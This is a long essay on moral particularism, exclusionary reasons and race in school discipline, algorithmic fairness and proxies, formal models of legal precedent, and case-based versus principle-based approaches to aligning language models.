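Dancy answers that some reasons, which he calls *default reasons*, "arrive switched on", though circumstances may switch them off. Others are off until something switches them on. Pain, for example, counts against an act without further explanation. If it counts in favour, perhaps because it is part of an athletic achievement, something about the situation has to explain why. On this view race would arrive switched off, so a deputy head who counted it would have to explain why, while a colleague who ignored it would not.

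McKeever and Ridge argue that Dancy's definition of a default reason fails. He says that a default reason needs no enabler, meaning a background condition that must hold for the reason to count. Suppose that pain always counts against an act unless it is part of an athletic achievement or a deserved punishment. Then the absence of both exceptions is an enabler. Any reason that circumstances can stop from counting needs an enabler in this sense, so the only default reasons left are those that never vary, which are not the ones Dancy wanted to describe.

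In *Defeasibility And The Normative Grasp Of Context*, Lance and Little rely instead on normal conditions. They think we can understand the exceptions to a moral generalisation only by understanding the normal case. To understand why lying is acceptable in the board game Diplomacy, for example, we have to know that the players agreed to these rules in a world where lying usually counts against an act. McKeever and Ridge find this interesting but doubt that it separates pain and pleasure from shoelaces. A puritan who has never thought that pleasure counts in favour of anything can still understand why sadistic pleasure counts against an act.

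Garrett Cullity, in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2002), appeals to what is normal. He thinks the enjoyment an act would bring is a reason to do it unless something such as malice undermines that reason. We don't have to add "and it isn't malicious" because explanations take normal conditions for granted. If the trees beside a vineyard never flower before the harvest, nobody explains the birds' damage to the grapes by saying that the trees weren't in flower.

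Väyrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, argues that a default reason need not be a reason in most cases, or even normally. He compares claims about reasons to claims like "turtles live to a grand old age", which is true even though most turtles die in infancy on their way to the sea. He then imagines a Nasty World, whose inhabitants are so deceitful and coercive that they obtain most promises by manipulation. Promises there would not normally give anyone a reason to keep them, but an honest promise still could. How often a factor counts depends on what the world happens to be like, and Väyrynen thinks no theory of reasons should try to settle that.

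Väyrynen also rejects the idea that a promise comes switched on as a reason by itself. In his view, keeping a promise matters because it serves something valuable, such as fidelity or a useful social practice. He would therefore rather call a promise a defeasible reason, meaning one that something could undermine.

McKeever and Ridge accept one modest version of default reasons, in which a default is whatever the people in a conversation take as given. When Sally's friends ask why Harry is upset, she only needs to say that he ran into Helen, because they all know about the divorce. In the same way, "it would hurt" is usually enough to explain why someone should not do something. Defaults of this kind can differ from one group to another. McKeever and Ridge imagine creatures with hard shells, like crabs, who feel pain almost only in athletic contests. They would probably not presume that pain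 counts against an act.

This version does not help the girl with the phone. In a school where every teacher assumed that Black students need firmer handling, "she's Black" would pass as a complete explanation, and a teacher who ignored her race would have to justify himself. McKeever and Ridge speak of common *knowledge*, and a false belief isn't knowledge, but these teachers could not learn from their staffroom conversation that they were wrong.

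### Why consistency is not enough

Comparing verdicts would not help the school much in catching racism, because someone can apply an objectionable rule consistently, like the person in Dancy's example who lies only to strangers. Asking for explanations does not help much either. Suppose the deputy head suspends a Black girl for cheating and warns a white boy for the same offence. According to Dancy's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a generalist might demand a principle that distinguishes the two cases, while a particularist might demand only a reason. A racist can supply both. His reason is that she is Black, and his principle is that Black students who cheat get suspended. Dancy points out that we also expect moral principles to be impartial, but someone must then say what impartiality requires.

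In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare argued that moral judgements are *universalizable*. If the deputy head thinks he ought to suspend this girl, he must also think that anyone ought to do the same in a situation with the same general features, whoever would be suspended. He can't make an exception for his own daughter merely because she is his. But being Black is a general feature, so a rule that treats Black students more harshly passes this part of Hare's test.

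Hare therefore added that a moral judgement is also a prescription, which a person can sincerely make only if he is willing to see it carried out. The deputy head has to imagine being a Black student, with her feelings and interests, and ask whether he accepts that the school should suspend him in that case too. Hare expected that most people would not be able to accept this and would give up the rule.

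Hare knew that some people might accept it. He imagined telling a Nazi that his real parents were Jews, and asked whether the man would then agree that the regime should send him and his family to a concentration camp. Hare called someone who sincerely agreed a *fanatic*, and admitted that logic alone could not refute him. He thought such people were rare. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he argued that anyone who fully imagined the victims' suffering would come to share their wish to avoid it. A fanatic could then still endorse the persecution only if he wanted it more than all the victims together wanted to escape it, and Hare did not expect to meet a desire that strong. But most people believe that persecution would be wrong however badly somebody wanted it, and Hare's argument does not explain why.

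The more common difficulty is that few teachers would think they were following the racist rule. A deputy head who does not realise that race has influenced him will never test that rule. If he is asked to imagine being the girl, he will imagine being a repeat offender who deserves to be suspended.

### When race may count

The line on the sheet avoids these difficulties by simply stating that race does not count. That line was written for school punishments, and the broader principle that race never counts in any kind of judgement is false.

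For example, one boy tells another to go back where he came from. This is probably a racist insult if the speaker is white and the other boy is Asian, but not if they are brothers quarrelling over a bedroom. The deputy head can't tell how serious the remark was without knowing something about race.

Or suppose the school discovers that for ten years it suspended Black students for things that earned white students a warning, and it decides to clear the unfair suspensions from their records. It has to look at race to find the right files, so even someone who wants to compensate only the actual victims of discrimination has to consider race. Wider remedies, such as scholarships for Black applicants, are more controversial because they may help people the school never wronged.

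A director casting a film about Martin Luther King may look for a Black actor, but she would have no excuse for considering race when hiring an accountant. Even in casting, how race matters depends on the production. The musical *Hamilton*, for example, deliberately cast non-white actors as America's founders.

Race is relevant in these cases, but in Hicks's terms only indirectly. It affects what the remark meant, who suffered the discrimination and whether the audience will accept the portrayal. Replacing the flat principle with "race never counts directly" would allow for this, but it would also allow a common form of discrimination. Suppose Black students at the school did reoffend more often, perhaps because of how the school had treated them. A deputy head who gave the girl a longer suspension as a precaution would be using her race indirectly, as evidence of what she might do.

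### A reason not to act on a reason

Joseph Raz developed a more useful idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). An *exclusionary reason* is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz's example is Colin, who has promised his wife that he will base decisions about their son's education only on the boy's interests. Colin then considers a school whose fees would prevent him from leaving his job to write a book. His wish to write is a good reason to save money. The promise excludes that reason from this decision rather than outweighing it, and Colin may still consider it when he buys a car.

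Raz's idea fits the case of the longer suspension better than the claim that race is no reason at all. If the school's figures were accurate, a student's race would be some evidence about her future conduct, and such evidence is normally a reason to take precautions. The school can still refuse to act on that reason, on the ground that she should answer for what she has done and not for what other Black students do. An exclusionary reason also leaves the judge free to know about the excluded factor, so the deputy head may look at the line that records race when he checks whether his past penalties have been fair.

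Cullity suggests a way to say what the exclusion covers. He thinks that enjoyment counts in favour of some acts and not others, but that making other people suffer for your own enjoyment always counts against an act. The second consideration does not vary because its description includes the agent's motive. Similarly, race itself may or may not be relevant, but punishing someone more severely because of her race seems always to count against an act.

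The school could therefore replace the line on the sheet with a narrower one: "When deciding whether a student did wrong and what penalty she deserves, do not act on her race or on anything you infer about her from it. You may consider race where it is part of what one person did to another, or part of a past wrong that the school is putting right." This principle does not cover casting a film, because the director is not deciding what anybody deserves.

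To apply the narrower principle, the deputy head can imagine a *contrast pair*, two cases alike in everything except one factor. If he changes the race recorded in the file of the girl with the phone, the penalty should stay the same. But changing the race of the boy who was told to go back where he came from also changes what happened to the boy, so a different verdict isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

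Väyrynen has an account of why some exceptions are not arbitrary, which offers a reply to a critic who says that exceptions like these are no better than the ones people make for themselves. He thinks that a moral principle rests on a value, its *normative basis*, which explains both why a factor counts and when it stops counting. Many egalitarians, for instance, believe that we have a reason to help people who are worse off than others, unless they are so by their own choice. Comparative fairness explains both the rule and the exception. The basis for excluding race might be that people have equal standing and should answer only for their own conduct. Ignoring the girl's race and recognising a racist insult both serve that value, but an exception for "the sort of family that causes trouble" would not.

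Even the narrower principle needs another exception. If a witness saw a white boy take a laptop from the library, the school can clear a Black boy of the theft because of his race. Väyrynen's approach can explain this, since the witness described one person's conduct and made no prediction about a group. But the example also supports Dancy, who would expect such exceptions to keep turning up, and someone has to notice them without help from the principle.

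### A guard against favouritism

However the principle is best stated, a judge may need one for practical reasons. When people make an exception for themselves, they usually justify it by finding some difference between their own case and everybody else's, and there always is one. Philosophers call this *special pleading*. Ridge and McKeever write in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that principles might help, because a person can adopt one before he has anything to gain by breaking it. If he has also announced it publicly, a convenient exception will look like a lack of commitment. They cite George Ainslie's evidence that public resolutions help people to stop smoking, even though any one cigarette would make hardly any difference.

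Racial favouritism works in a similar way, though the judge may gain nothing from it. A deputy head might find a white boy's confession sincere and a Black girl's confession calculating, and think he was simply paying attention to detail.

David McNaughton, who developed particularism alongside Dancy, calls moral principles "at best useless and at worst a hindrance". He thinks they make people inflexible and lead them to force complicated situations into familiar categories. Dancy describes people who refuse to make the obvious decision because they can't reconcile it with an earlier one. The flat principle about race illustrates the problem, since a deputy head who refused on principle to notice race could not recognise a racist insult. Dancy's remedy for special pleading is to look again, as hard as one can, at the reasons in the case. He admits that this can fail, but principles can fail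 too.

Ridge and McKeever report that generalists find Dancy's advice unrealistic, given human nature. They also mention a proposal to settle the matter by looking at research in other fields, much of which suggests that rules outperform expert judgement. Race adds a further difficulty, because unfairness often isn't visible in the case itself. The girl's suspension may seem reasonable from her file alone, and look unfair only beside the warnings that white students received for the same thing. Dancy allows judges to learn from other cases, so the deputy head could compare them, but he would have to think of comparing them *by race*, which the line on the sheet gives him a reason to do.

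The girl's mother also has an interest in what the deputy head will do. A review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes two imaginary well-behaved people, Gerry and Patty. Gerry is predictable because he accepts a set of principles, and Patty because she reliably judges the reasons in each case. Dancy thinks we can generally rely on people like Patty. That would do little to reassure a Black student's mother at a school that has been unfair for ten years. Stephen Darwall argues that people need principles they can state publicly if they are to hold one another to account. Particularists answer that people can do this by discussing the reasons in the particular case. The mother could try that, but if the school has published a principle about race, she does not first have to persuade anyone that race should not have counted.

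For this purpose the flat principle has an advantage over the narrower one, because a special pleader could exploit any exception. The school could use the narrower principle as its standard for what makes a penalty fair, and still tell a new deputy head to ignore race when he punishes students for cheating in exams. He would pass any complaint about a racist insult to a more experienced colleague. Ridge and McKeever point out that someone could be a particularist about standards and still recommend simple guides of this kind, though as far as they know nobody has.

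## What a record of decided cases settles and what it leaves open

A deputy head who has only the binder must work out from old verdicts what his predecessors were going by. Suppose it holds the files of 100 students who cheated in exams, that they come from two racial groups, A and B, and that the school either suspended or warned each of them. Fifty had an earlier offence and fifty did not, but the groups differ sharply:

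| | Earlier offence | No earlier offence |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 45 | 5 |
| Group B | 5 | 45 |

These are made-up numbers, and few real schools would be so lopsided, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

### Fair judges and racist judges

Suppose first that his predecessors were fair, and suspended every student with an earlier offence and no one else. The rule "suspend if there is an earlier offence" then gives the right verdict in all 100 files. The rule "suspend if the student is from group A" does so in 90, failing only on the five repeat offenders from group B and the five first offenders from group A. Those ten files are therefore the only evidence that race did not matter.

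Without them, both rules fit the remaining ninety files perfectly, and nine thousand files of the same two kinds would be just as ambiguous. The single-neuron network from the beginning of the report shows what can happen when it learns from such files. Its two inputs are earlier offence and group A, each coded as +1 for yes and −1 for no. The two inputs are identical in all ninety files, so each correction changes both weights by the same amount, and weights that start equal stay equal. The network soon gets all ninety verdicts right. But for a repeat offender from group B, the inputs are +1 and −1, so the equal weights cancel, the score is 0 and the network gives her a 0.5 probability of suspension. It gives a repeat offender from group A a probability close to 1, even though no judge at this school ever treated the two groups differently.

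If different judges saw the same 100 students, and suspended everyone from group A and warned everyone from group B, "suspend if the student is from group A" would fit all 100 files and "suspend if there is an earlier offence" would fit 90. The files of the ten unusual students, which were evidence that the fair judges were not racist, would now be evidence that these judges are. A learner who looks for the rule that fits best would learn the racist one, which correctly describes what the judges did. More files from the same judges would only confirm it.

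Comparing the groups' overall suspension rates would not distinguish the fair judges from the racist ones very well. The fair judges suspended 90 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B, while the racist judges suspended 100 per cent of group A and none of group B. To tell the judges apart, we have to compare how they treated similar offenders from each group. The racist judges suspended all 45 repeat offenders from group A and none of the five from group B. But anyone who makes that comparison has already decided that an earlier offence is a relevant similarity.

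### Taking race out of the files

The obvious remedy is to delete the column that records race. This meets the standard that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call *fairness through unawareness*, under which an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute such as race.

Suppose the school deletes the column but keeps each student's address. Of the fifty students in group A, 48 live in Northside, and of the fifty in group B, 48 live in Southside, so neighbourhood matches group in 96 of the 100 files. If the verdicts came from the racist judges, "suspend if the student lives in Northside" reproduces 96 of them, while "suspend if there is an earlier offence" still reproduces only 90. The learner will choose neighbourhood, which has become a *proxy*, a permitted factor that correlates with an illicit one closely enough to stand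 in for it.

Using both the neighbourhood and earlier-offences columns may not help. Suppose the four students who live on the unexpected side of town are two repeat offenders from group A and two first offenders from group B. Then the rule that best predicts the verdicts from these columns uses only neighbourhood.

Deleting race helps if the verdicts were fair. Among the ninety typical files, earlier offence fits all ninety verdicts and neighbourhood fits 86, so with race removed, the right rule fits best. Deleting race doesn't help if the verdicts were racist, because whatever best predicts race then best predicts the penalty. Real files also contain names, primary schools, sports and home languages, which a network can combine to predict race well even though each may predict it poorly alone.

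Unawareness can even create unfairness where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals her aggressiveness, plus one point if she belongs to that race. Two drivers both have a taste for red of 3. The first belongs to that race, so her aggressiveness is 2, while the second driver's is 3. An insurer who sees only their cars will charge them the same, though the first is the safer driver. An insurer who also knows their race can subtract the extra point.

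A school could try something similar if its judges had based their decisions partly on conduct and partly on race. It could train the network with race as an input, so that the weight on race captures the prejudice, and then enter the same race for every student when the network makes decisions. This would not work with the racist judges in the example, because they ignored conduct and the network would have nothing left to base its decisions on.

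### What contrast pairs can cure

A teacher can deal with the ambiguous record by adding a contrast pair. She takes the file of a repeat offender from group A, changes only the group to B, and asks a fair judge for both verdicts. The judge suspends both students, which refutes the rule "suspend if the student is from group A", even though that rule fitted all ninety typical files. In the little network, the new file raises the weight on earlier offences and lowers the weight on race by the same amount. One such file among ninety will change the weights only slightly, so the teacher would want to add several or make each count for more.

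The pair of cases is informative because she chose to vary race. Someone who had never suspected that race mattered might have varied a detail like the clarinet instead. A strict holist would say that the pair shows only that race made no difference to *this* penalty. To apply the result to the next student, a learner has to assume that race works the same way across a class of cases, which is what a principle of relevance states.

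Contrast pairs cannot correct prejudiced verdicts. If the racist judges decide the pair, they will suspend one student and warn the other, and the learner will pick up the racist rule faster than before. But the two files together make the prejudice plain to anyone who already thinks it wrong, which neither file could do alone.

A contrast pair can mislead when a network relies on proxies. If the network was never given the race column, its answer will stay the same when a tester changes that column, so it will pass the test even while suspending nearly all of group A because of where they live. The tester would have to change the neighbourhood, the name, or whatever other proxy the network uses.

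Kusner and colleagues offer a definition that avoids this. A decision is *counterfactually fair* to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group, allowing for everything else about her that would then have been different. Write *G* for her group, *X* for the rest of her file, *U* for background facts that her group did not cause, and *Ŷ* for the decision. For a student from group *a*, and any other group *b*, the definition requires that for every possible decision *y*

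P(*Ŷ*(*G*←*a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*G*←*b*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*).

The arrow means setting her group to that value and letting its effects follow. The calculation infers the background facts from her actual file, changes her group, and then works out the new file and the decision it would lead to.

Suppose that most families live where others of their group live, and that a few, for reasons unconnected with race, do not. If a girl from group A lives in Northside, her address suggests that her family follows the usual pattern. Had she been from group B, she would then have lived in Southside, and the neighbourhood rule would have warned her instead of suspending her. The rule is therefore unfair to her, although it never uses race.

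The rule about earlier offences may fail as well. Perhaps group A did cheat more often, for reasons unrelated to how anyone treated them. Or perhaps teachers searched their phones at every exam and hardly ever searched anyone else's, so being in group A made a student more likely to have an earlier offence on file. Kusner and colleagues describe the same problem in arrest records. There are more arrests where there are more police, and a clean record shows only that nobody caught the person. Either explanation could produce the table of 100 students, so we cannot tell from the files which is true.

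Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on strong assumptions about what causes what. They prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it uses only facts that are not effects of the protected attribute, but few facts in a school file would safely qualify. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that we must first choose which counterfactual worlds to compare with ours. In the girl's case, we would have to decide whether, had she been white, she would have had the same parents, lived on the same street and had the same friends.

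A school may have caught a girl cheating two years ago only because it was watching her more closely. Some people will think she should answer for it because she did cheat, and others will think the school may not use what it found that way. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of their definition that permit some effects of race to influence a decision and forbid others, so using one also requires a moral choice about which effects to permit.

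### The price of holism

So far the learner has considered two or three factors. With ten yes-or-no factors, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. The number a learner needs to see depends on what it can assume about how the factors combine.

If each factor has a fixed weight, as in the single-neuron network, there are 11 numbers to learn, consisting of ten weights and one threshold. If each factor's effect can also depend on each of the others, so that confessing counts for less when the student planned the cheating, the 45 pairs of factors bring the total to 56 numbers. If any factor can change its role in any combination of circumstances, nothing learned about one kind of case carries over to another, and there are 1,024 separate verdicts to learn.

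| What the learner assumes | 10 factors | 9 factors (race excluded) | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each factor has a fixed weight | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Factors also interact in pairs | 56 | 46 | 211 |
| Any combination may be special | 1,024 | 512 | 1,048,576 |

Each file covers one kind of case, so a binder of 200 files would leave at least 824 of the 1,024 kinds open. Dancy's good judge does better by learning from similar cases, but this works only where reasons vary with some regularity.

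The table also shows a reason for stating principles of relevance that has nothing to do with prejudice: they reduce how much there is to learn. If race is excluded, a learner with fixed weights has 10 numbers to learn instead of 11, while a learner who assumes nothing has 512 verdicts to learn instead of 1,024, and each further exclusion halves what is left. The more freely reasons vary from case to case, the more a learner gains from knowing that some factors never count.

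### Programs that argue from precedent

Lawyers have long learned from decided cases, because courts in common-law countries such as England and the United States are supposed to follow *precedent*, the earlier decisions of certain courts. In the 1980s Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that constructs arguments about trade secrets, usually for cases where a company accuses a rival of taking its confidential information. Sunstein (2001), in *Of Artificial Intelligence and Legal Reasoning*, reports that HYPO can find similar cases, rank them, and supply arguments for treating them as alike or different, often the same arguments that judges used.

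HYPO relies on people to decide what matters. They first describe each case using a fixed list of factors and settle which side each factor favours. The *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2021), for example, reduces the case *Yokana* to three factors and the fact that the plaintiff lost. HYPO then ranks one precedent above another if it shares with the new dispute every factor that the other shares, plus at least one more. For the girl with the phone, an old case with both an earlier offence and a confession would rank above one with only the earlier offence.

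CATO, which Vincent Aleven developed with Ashley in the 1990s to teach law students, adds links between factors and the broader issues they bear on. For example, a company will have trouble showing that it had a secret if it told it to outsiders, or if anyone could take its product apart and copy it. A student can play down the difference between two such cases by arguing that their different facts raise the same issue.

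Neither program's list of factors included the parties' race, so neither could pick up racism from the courts or discover it if it was there. Nor could they use a resemblance that their designers had not foreseen. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, concluded that such analogies require broad common-sense knowledge of the world, and that programs would probably remain unable to draw them in novel situations. That prediction now looks wrong, because language models acquire a great deal of this knowledge from text. But because they have no fixed list of factors, they can also pick up any factor that the text reveals, including race.

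### How much one decision binds

Formal models of precedent can be used to calculate what a stated reason adds to a bare verdict. Suppose the school recognises ten factors. Five favour suspension: an earlier offence, planning the cheating, lying about it, helping others to cheat and cheating in a final exam. Five favour a warning: owning up, illness, youth, unclear instructions and a family crisis. A boy with an earlier offence planned his cheating, but he was ill and owned up. The school suspended him.

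If the file gives no reason, the deputy head can still argue *a fortiori*, that is, from a weaker case to a stronger one. He must suspend any student whose case for suspension is at least as strong as the boy's. John Horty, the logician whose work on defaults came up earlier, made this idea precise in what he called the *result model*. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) gives the condition in symbols. Write *F*⁺ for the factors in the old case that favour its outcome and *F*⁻ for those against it, and *N*⁺ and *N*⁻ for the corresponding factors in the new case. The old case governs the new one if

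*F*⁺ ⊆ *N*⁺ and *N*⁻ ⊆ *F*⁻.

An old case binds a new one when the new case has every factor that favoured the old outcome and no opposing factor that the old case lacked. The boy's case therefore binds the school whenever a student has an earlier offence, planned the cheating, and has no mitigating factor other than illness or owning up. The other three factors for suspension may each be present or absent (2³ = 8 combinations), and so may illness and owning up (2² = 4), so the boy's case settles 8 × 4 = 32 of the 1,024 possible kinds of case.

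Now suppose the file also records that the school suspended him *because of his earlier offence*. In the *reason model*, which Horty developed from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond, this means that an earlier offence was enough by itself to outweigh illness and owning up. Planning and the other three factors for suspension can now each be present or absent, so the decision binds 2⁴ × 2² = 64 kinds of case. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) treats the result model as the special case in which the reason includes every factor on the winning side.

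The school could have bound the same 64 kinds of case without stating a reason if it had also suspended a student who was just like the boy except that he copied on impulse. The two files would then be a contrast pair. A stated reason, if true, can therefore save the school from having to find such a pair.

In *Do precedents create rules?*, Lamond argues that precedents do not work like rules. On his view, a court decides on the balance of reasons in the case before it, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. This explains the common practice of *distinguishing*, in which a judge declines to follow a precedent because the new case differs in some important way. If the next repeat offender was ill, owned up and also had a family crisis, the deputy head may warn her without contradicting any earlier decision.

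On the traditional account, a judge who distinguishes a case is narrowing its rule. Joseph Raz set out two conditions for doing so. The judge may change the old rule only by adding restrictions, and the new rule must still support the old result. Horty proved that a judge who keeps to these conditions is free to make exactly the same decisions as one who follows the reason model.

The conditions on narrowing a rule do not prevent racist distinctions. If the suspended boy was Black, a deputy head could narrow the rule to "suspend if there is an earlier offence, unless the student is white". This meets the conditions because it only adds a restriction and the rule still supports the boy's suspension. The reason model allows this change only if being white is on the list of factors that favour a warning, so protection against such distinctions depends entirely on the list.

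The list of factors also affects whether anyone can see that something is wrong with the record. In the example of the hundred files and the racist judges, if earlier offences are the only factor on the list, the five warnings for repeat offenders in group B contradict the 45 suspensions for repeat offenders in group A. If "belongs to group A" is added as a factor favouring suspension, the racist record becomes consistent. A school that had excluded race from the list could check its own files for such contradictions, though a judge who wanted to hide a prejudice would try to find some other difference between the students.

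*A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) works through a similar conflict in trade-secrets law, where one precedent requires a new case to be decided for the plaintiff and another for the defendant. Lawyers often resolve such conflicts by following the higher court or the later decision. A school could do the same, but a head teacher's recent decision may be as prejudiced as her deputy's old one.

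### Two principles that fit every precedent

Even an honest and consistent record can leave an important question open. Sunstein gives the example of a copilot whose airline fired him for refusing to fly a plane he thought unsafe. Sunstein imagines a state where employers can generally fire people for any reason. Its courts have made exceptions for employees who refused to commit a crime, claimed compensation for an injury or helped the police. They have allowed employers to fire people for smoking at work, for telling a credit bureau that a bank might have broken regulations, and for political activity outside work.

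These decisions all fit the principle that an employer may never fire someone for reasonably judging that an action was necessary to save lives. They also fit the principle that an employer may always fire someone for refusing a superior's reasonable order, if it concerns the job and does not require a crime. The copilot would win under the first principle but lose under the second. Sunstein would ask which principle is better, and in particular whether letting copilots refuse would make flying safer or merely disrupt it. He thinks it is no use asking which precedent is "closer", because closeness depends on the principle.

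Sunstein concluded that HYPO could not really reason by analogy, because it had no way to judge principles. He called this a limit of 2001 technology and thought it might not last. He also accepted that precedents sometimes leave no room for choice. For example, if an employer may not fire someone for helping the authorities investigate drug use, it is hard to see how it could fire someone for helping them investigate tax fraud.

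Twenty years later, in *Analogical Reasoning*, Sunstein (2021) divided legal analogy into five steps and again found that the hardest is finding a principle that explains the earlier decision. The copilot's case has the same structure as the ninety ambiguous files. One more verdict, on a repeat offender from group B, would have settled what the judges were doing in those files, but the court in the copilot's case has to give the next verdict itself.

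### The case for beginning with cases

People may find it much easier to agree about cases than about principles, so none of this shows that they should begin with principles. In the 1970s Albert Jonsen sat on a national commission that advised the American government on research with human subjects, and Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher, worked for it. They noticed that the commissioners usually agreed about which experiments to allow but disagreed when they explained why. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that the commissioners' confidence lay in their particular judgements, and defended an old method that starts from such judgements.

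*Casuistry* begins with *paradigm cases*, where the right verdict is obvious, and moves to harder ones by asking how far each differs from the paradigm. A student who buys the exam paper and sells copies is a clear case of serious cheating, one who glances at a neighbour's screen and then looks away is not, and the girl with the phone falls somewhere between them. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, trace the practice to theologians and lawyers of the fourteenth to seventeenth centuries. They note that later scholars rejected it partly because it lent itself to manipulation, since a clever casuist could argue from an innocent case to almost anything.

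Sunstein's political argument for cases rests on his idea of *incompletely theorized agreements*, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) sets out. In these agreements, people accept the same outcome, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without agreeing on any deeper theory. A utilitarian, a Catholic and a Kantian might all agree that the girl should lose her mark but not be suspended. If the school waited for them to agree on a theory of punishment, it would never decide anything.

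Sunstein also thinks that attention to cases restrains judges. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a woman against her will. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes compared sterilisation with compulsory vaccination. Sunstein argues that the comparison concealed a sweeping principle about public welfare, which Holmes never tested against other cases. But the decision also shows that an analogy does little to restrain judges when nobody asks whether the resemblance is relevant.

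Starting from agreement can hide prejudice, because people can agree on a verdict for the same bad reason. In a school that had always been harsher to Black students, the cases that teachers found obvious would include some of the worst decisions. The teachers would feel no need to discuss their theories, so the reason might never come up.

### Dworkin's answer

Ronald Dworkin, Sunstein's main opponent in this debate, held that "analogy without theory is blind". He thought a judge must find an interpretation that *fits* the earlier decisions reasonably well and, of the interpretations that do, shows the law in the best moral light. Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, Hercules, thinks of possible principles before he reads the precedents.

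*Fit* in this sense requires a principle of justice as well as a statistical match. In one of Dworkin's examples, a mother suffered shock when she saw her injured family in hospital after a car accident, and the court had to decide whether the careless driver owed her compensation. The precedents had compensated people who were at the scene. Caputo explains that Hercules rejects one interpretation that matches the precedents because it does not state a principle of justice. It gives people at the scene a right to compensation and denies it to people who suffer later, without a moral reason for the difference.

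This test changes the result for the racist school. "Suspend if the student is from group A" fits all 100 of its verdicts, but it is not a principle of justice. "Suspend if there is an earlier offence" fits only 90, but Hercules could adopt it and treat the other ten verdicts as mistakes. A learner that judges rules only by how well they predict the verdicts could never make that choice. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*'s *Notes to Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* describes a milder version of this freedom, in which a court that finds no convincing rationale for an earlier case need not extend that case by analogy.

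A prejudiced Hercules could abuse the freedom to discard verdicts by dismissing the fair decisions as mistakes and keeping the unfair ones. Dworkin required most of the important precedents to fit, which limits the damage if they were mostly fair but increases it if they were not. He also conceded, as Caputo notes, that each judge would rely on a personal working idea of the law, and that many judgements would therefore be "a matter of feel or instinct rather than analysis". Someone in the position of the girl's mother could not inspect a judge's feel or instinct.

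Sunstein now partly agrees with Dworkin. He accepts that people cannot reason by analogy without some principle for deciding which similarities count. But he thinks Dworkin's slogan is too simple, because comparing cases also helps people find out which principles they actually hold. A teacher may believe she never excuses repeat offenders until she meets one she is sure the school should excuse.

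### Cases and principles for language models

Caputo applies both theories to *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. He compares Dworkin's test of fit to pretraining and Dworkin's moral test to fine-tuning on a constitution. The comparison is loose, as he says, because pretraining does not discard patterns for being unjust. He sees Sunstein's approach in proposals to guide models with collections of judged cases, including experiments with *case-law grounding*, which gives a model relevant precedents to consult.

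Feng and colleagues designed such a collection for legal questions that people ask chatbots. They began with 33 questions, many from an online forum. In six workshops, 20 legal experts discussed which kinds of answer would be appropriate and what would change their minds. One question came from the owner of a mobile game company that sold its users' data. The experts wanted to know whether any users were children, where the company operated and whether its advertisers also collected data. A language model then rewrote the question, changing one of these details at a time, and the researchers planned to have members of the public judge the possible answers to each version. These versions work much like contrast pairs. The experts' list serves the same purpose as HYPO's factors, so principles about which details matter enter the collection before the public judges any answers.

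Caputo objects to that list because experts may overlook what matters to other groups. He argues that a model should explore many more kinds of variation, from which a sense of relevant similarity might emerge. His objection is fair, since a few lawyers drawing up a list can leave out race but can just as easily leave out something important. Without the list, though, the kinds of case multiply quickly. With 20 factors and no assumptions about how they combine, there are more than a million, and the public will judge only a tiny fraction of them.

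Caputo also criticizes constitutions. If the principle is "be fair", a model fills in the meaning of "fair" from its training text, and nobody can predict what it will do in a new situation. He proposes combining the two methods. People would choose principles, a language model would write cases that test them, and the same people would decide the cases and explain their decisions. The cases would make the principles more definite, and where people with different principles chose the same outcome, the developers would have what Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo says experiments are needed to find out whether this would work.

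Such agreements could still carry a prejudice that most of the participants share. Caputo recognizes this danger, since he regards both neural networks and public votes on principles as majoritarian. Following Dworkin, who thought judges should defer less to majority opinion when minority rights are at stake, he wants a higher tier of principles that determine when the model should override the others. In his scheme, protection for minorities belongs in that tier and does not depend on what the cases show.

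## How people learn which factors matter, and whether written rules keep race out

A learner that assumed nothing about how ten factors combine would need 1,024 verdicts, one for each combination of present and absent factors. People need far fewer. Psychologists study how people do this by inventing rules that participants could not have met before, and in some of these experiments people settled on a rule after seeing a single case.

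### Guessing a rule from one case

Suppose a new student sees a teacher tell off a boy for dropping a crisp packet in the corridor. The rule could be that students must not drop litter, or that they must not let litter lie on the floor. She would break the second rule herself if she walked past the packet without picking it up. The telling-off fits both rules, but most people would assume the first. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) set out to explain such inferences in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*.

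The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes experiments in which people read about someone who broke an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, then judged whether others had broken it too. The examples gave only verdicts, without reasons. People applied the rule to others who caused such an outcome, but not to someone who merely failed to prevent one. To teach them a wider rule that also covered failures to prevent the outcome, the researchers had to include such failures among the examples.

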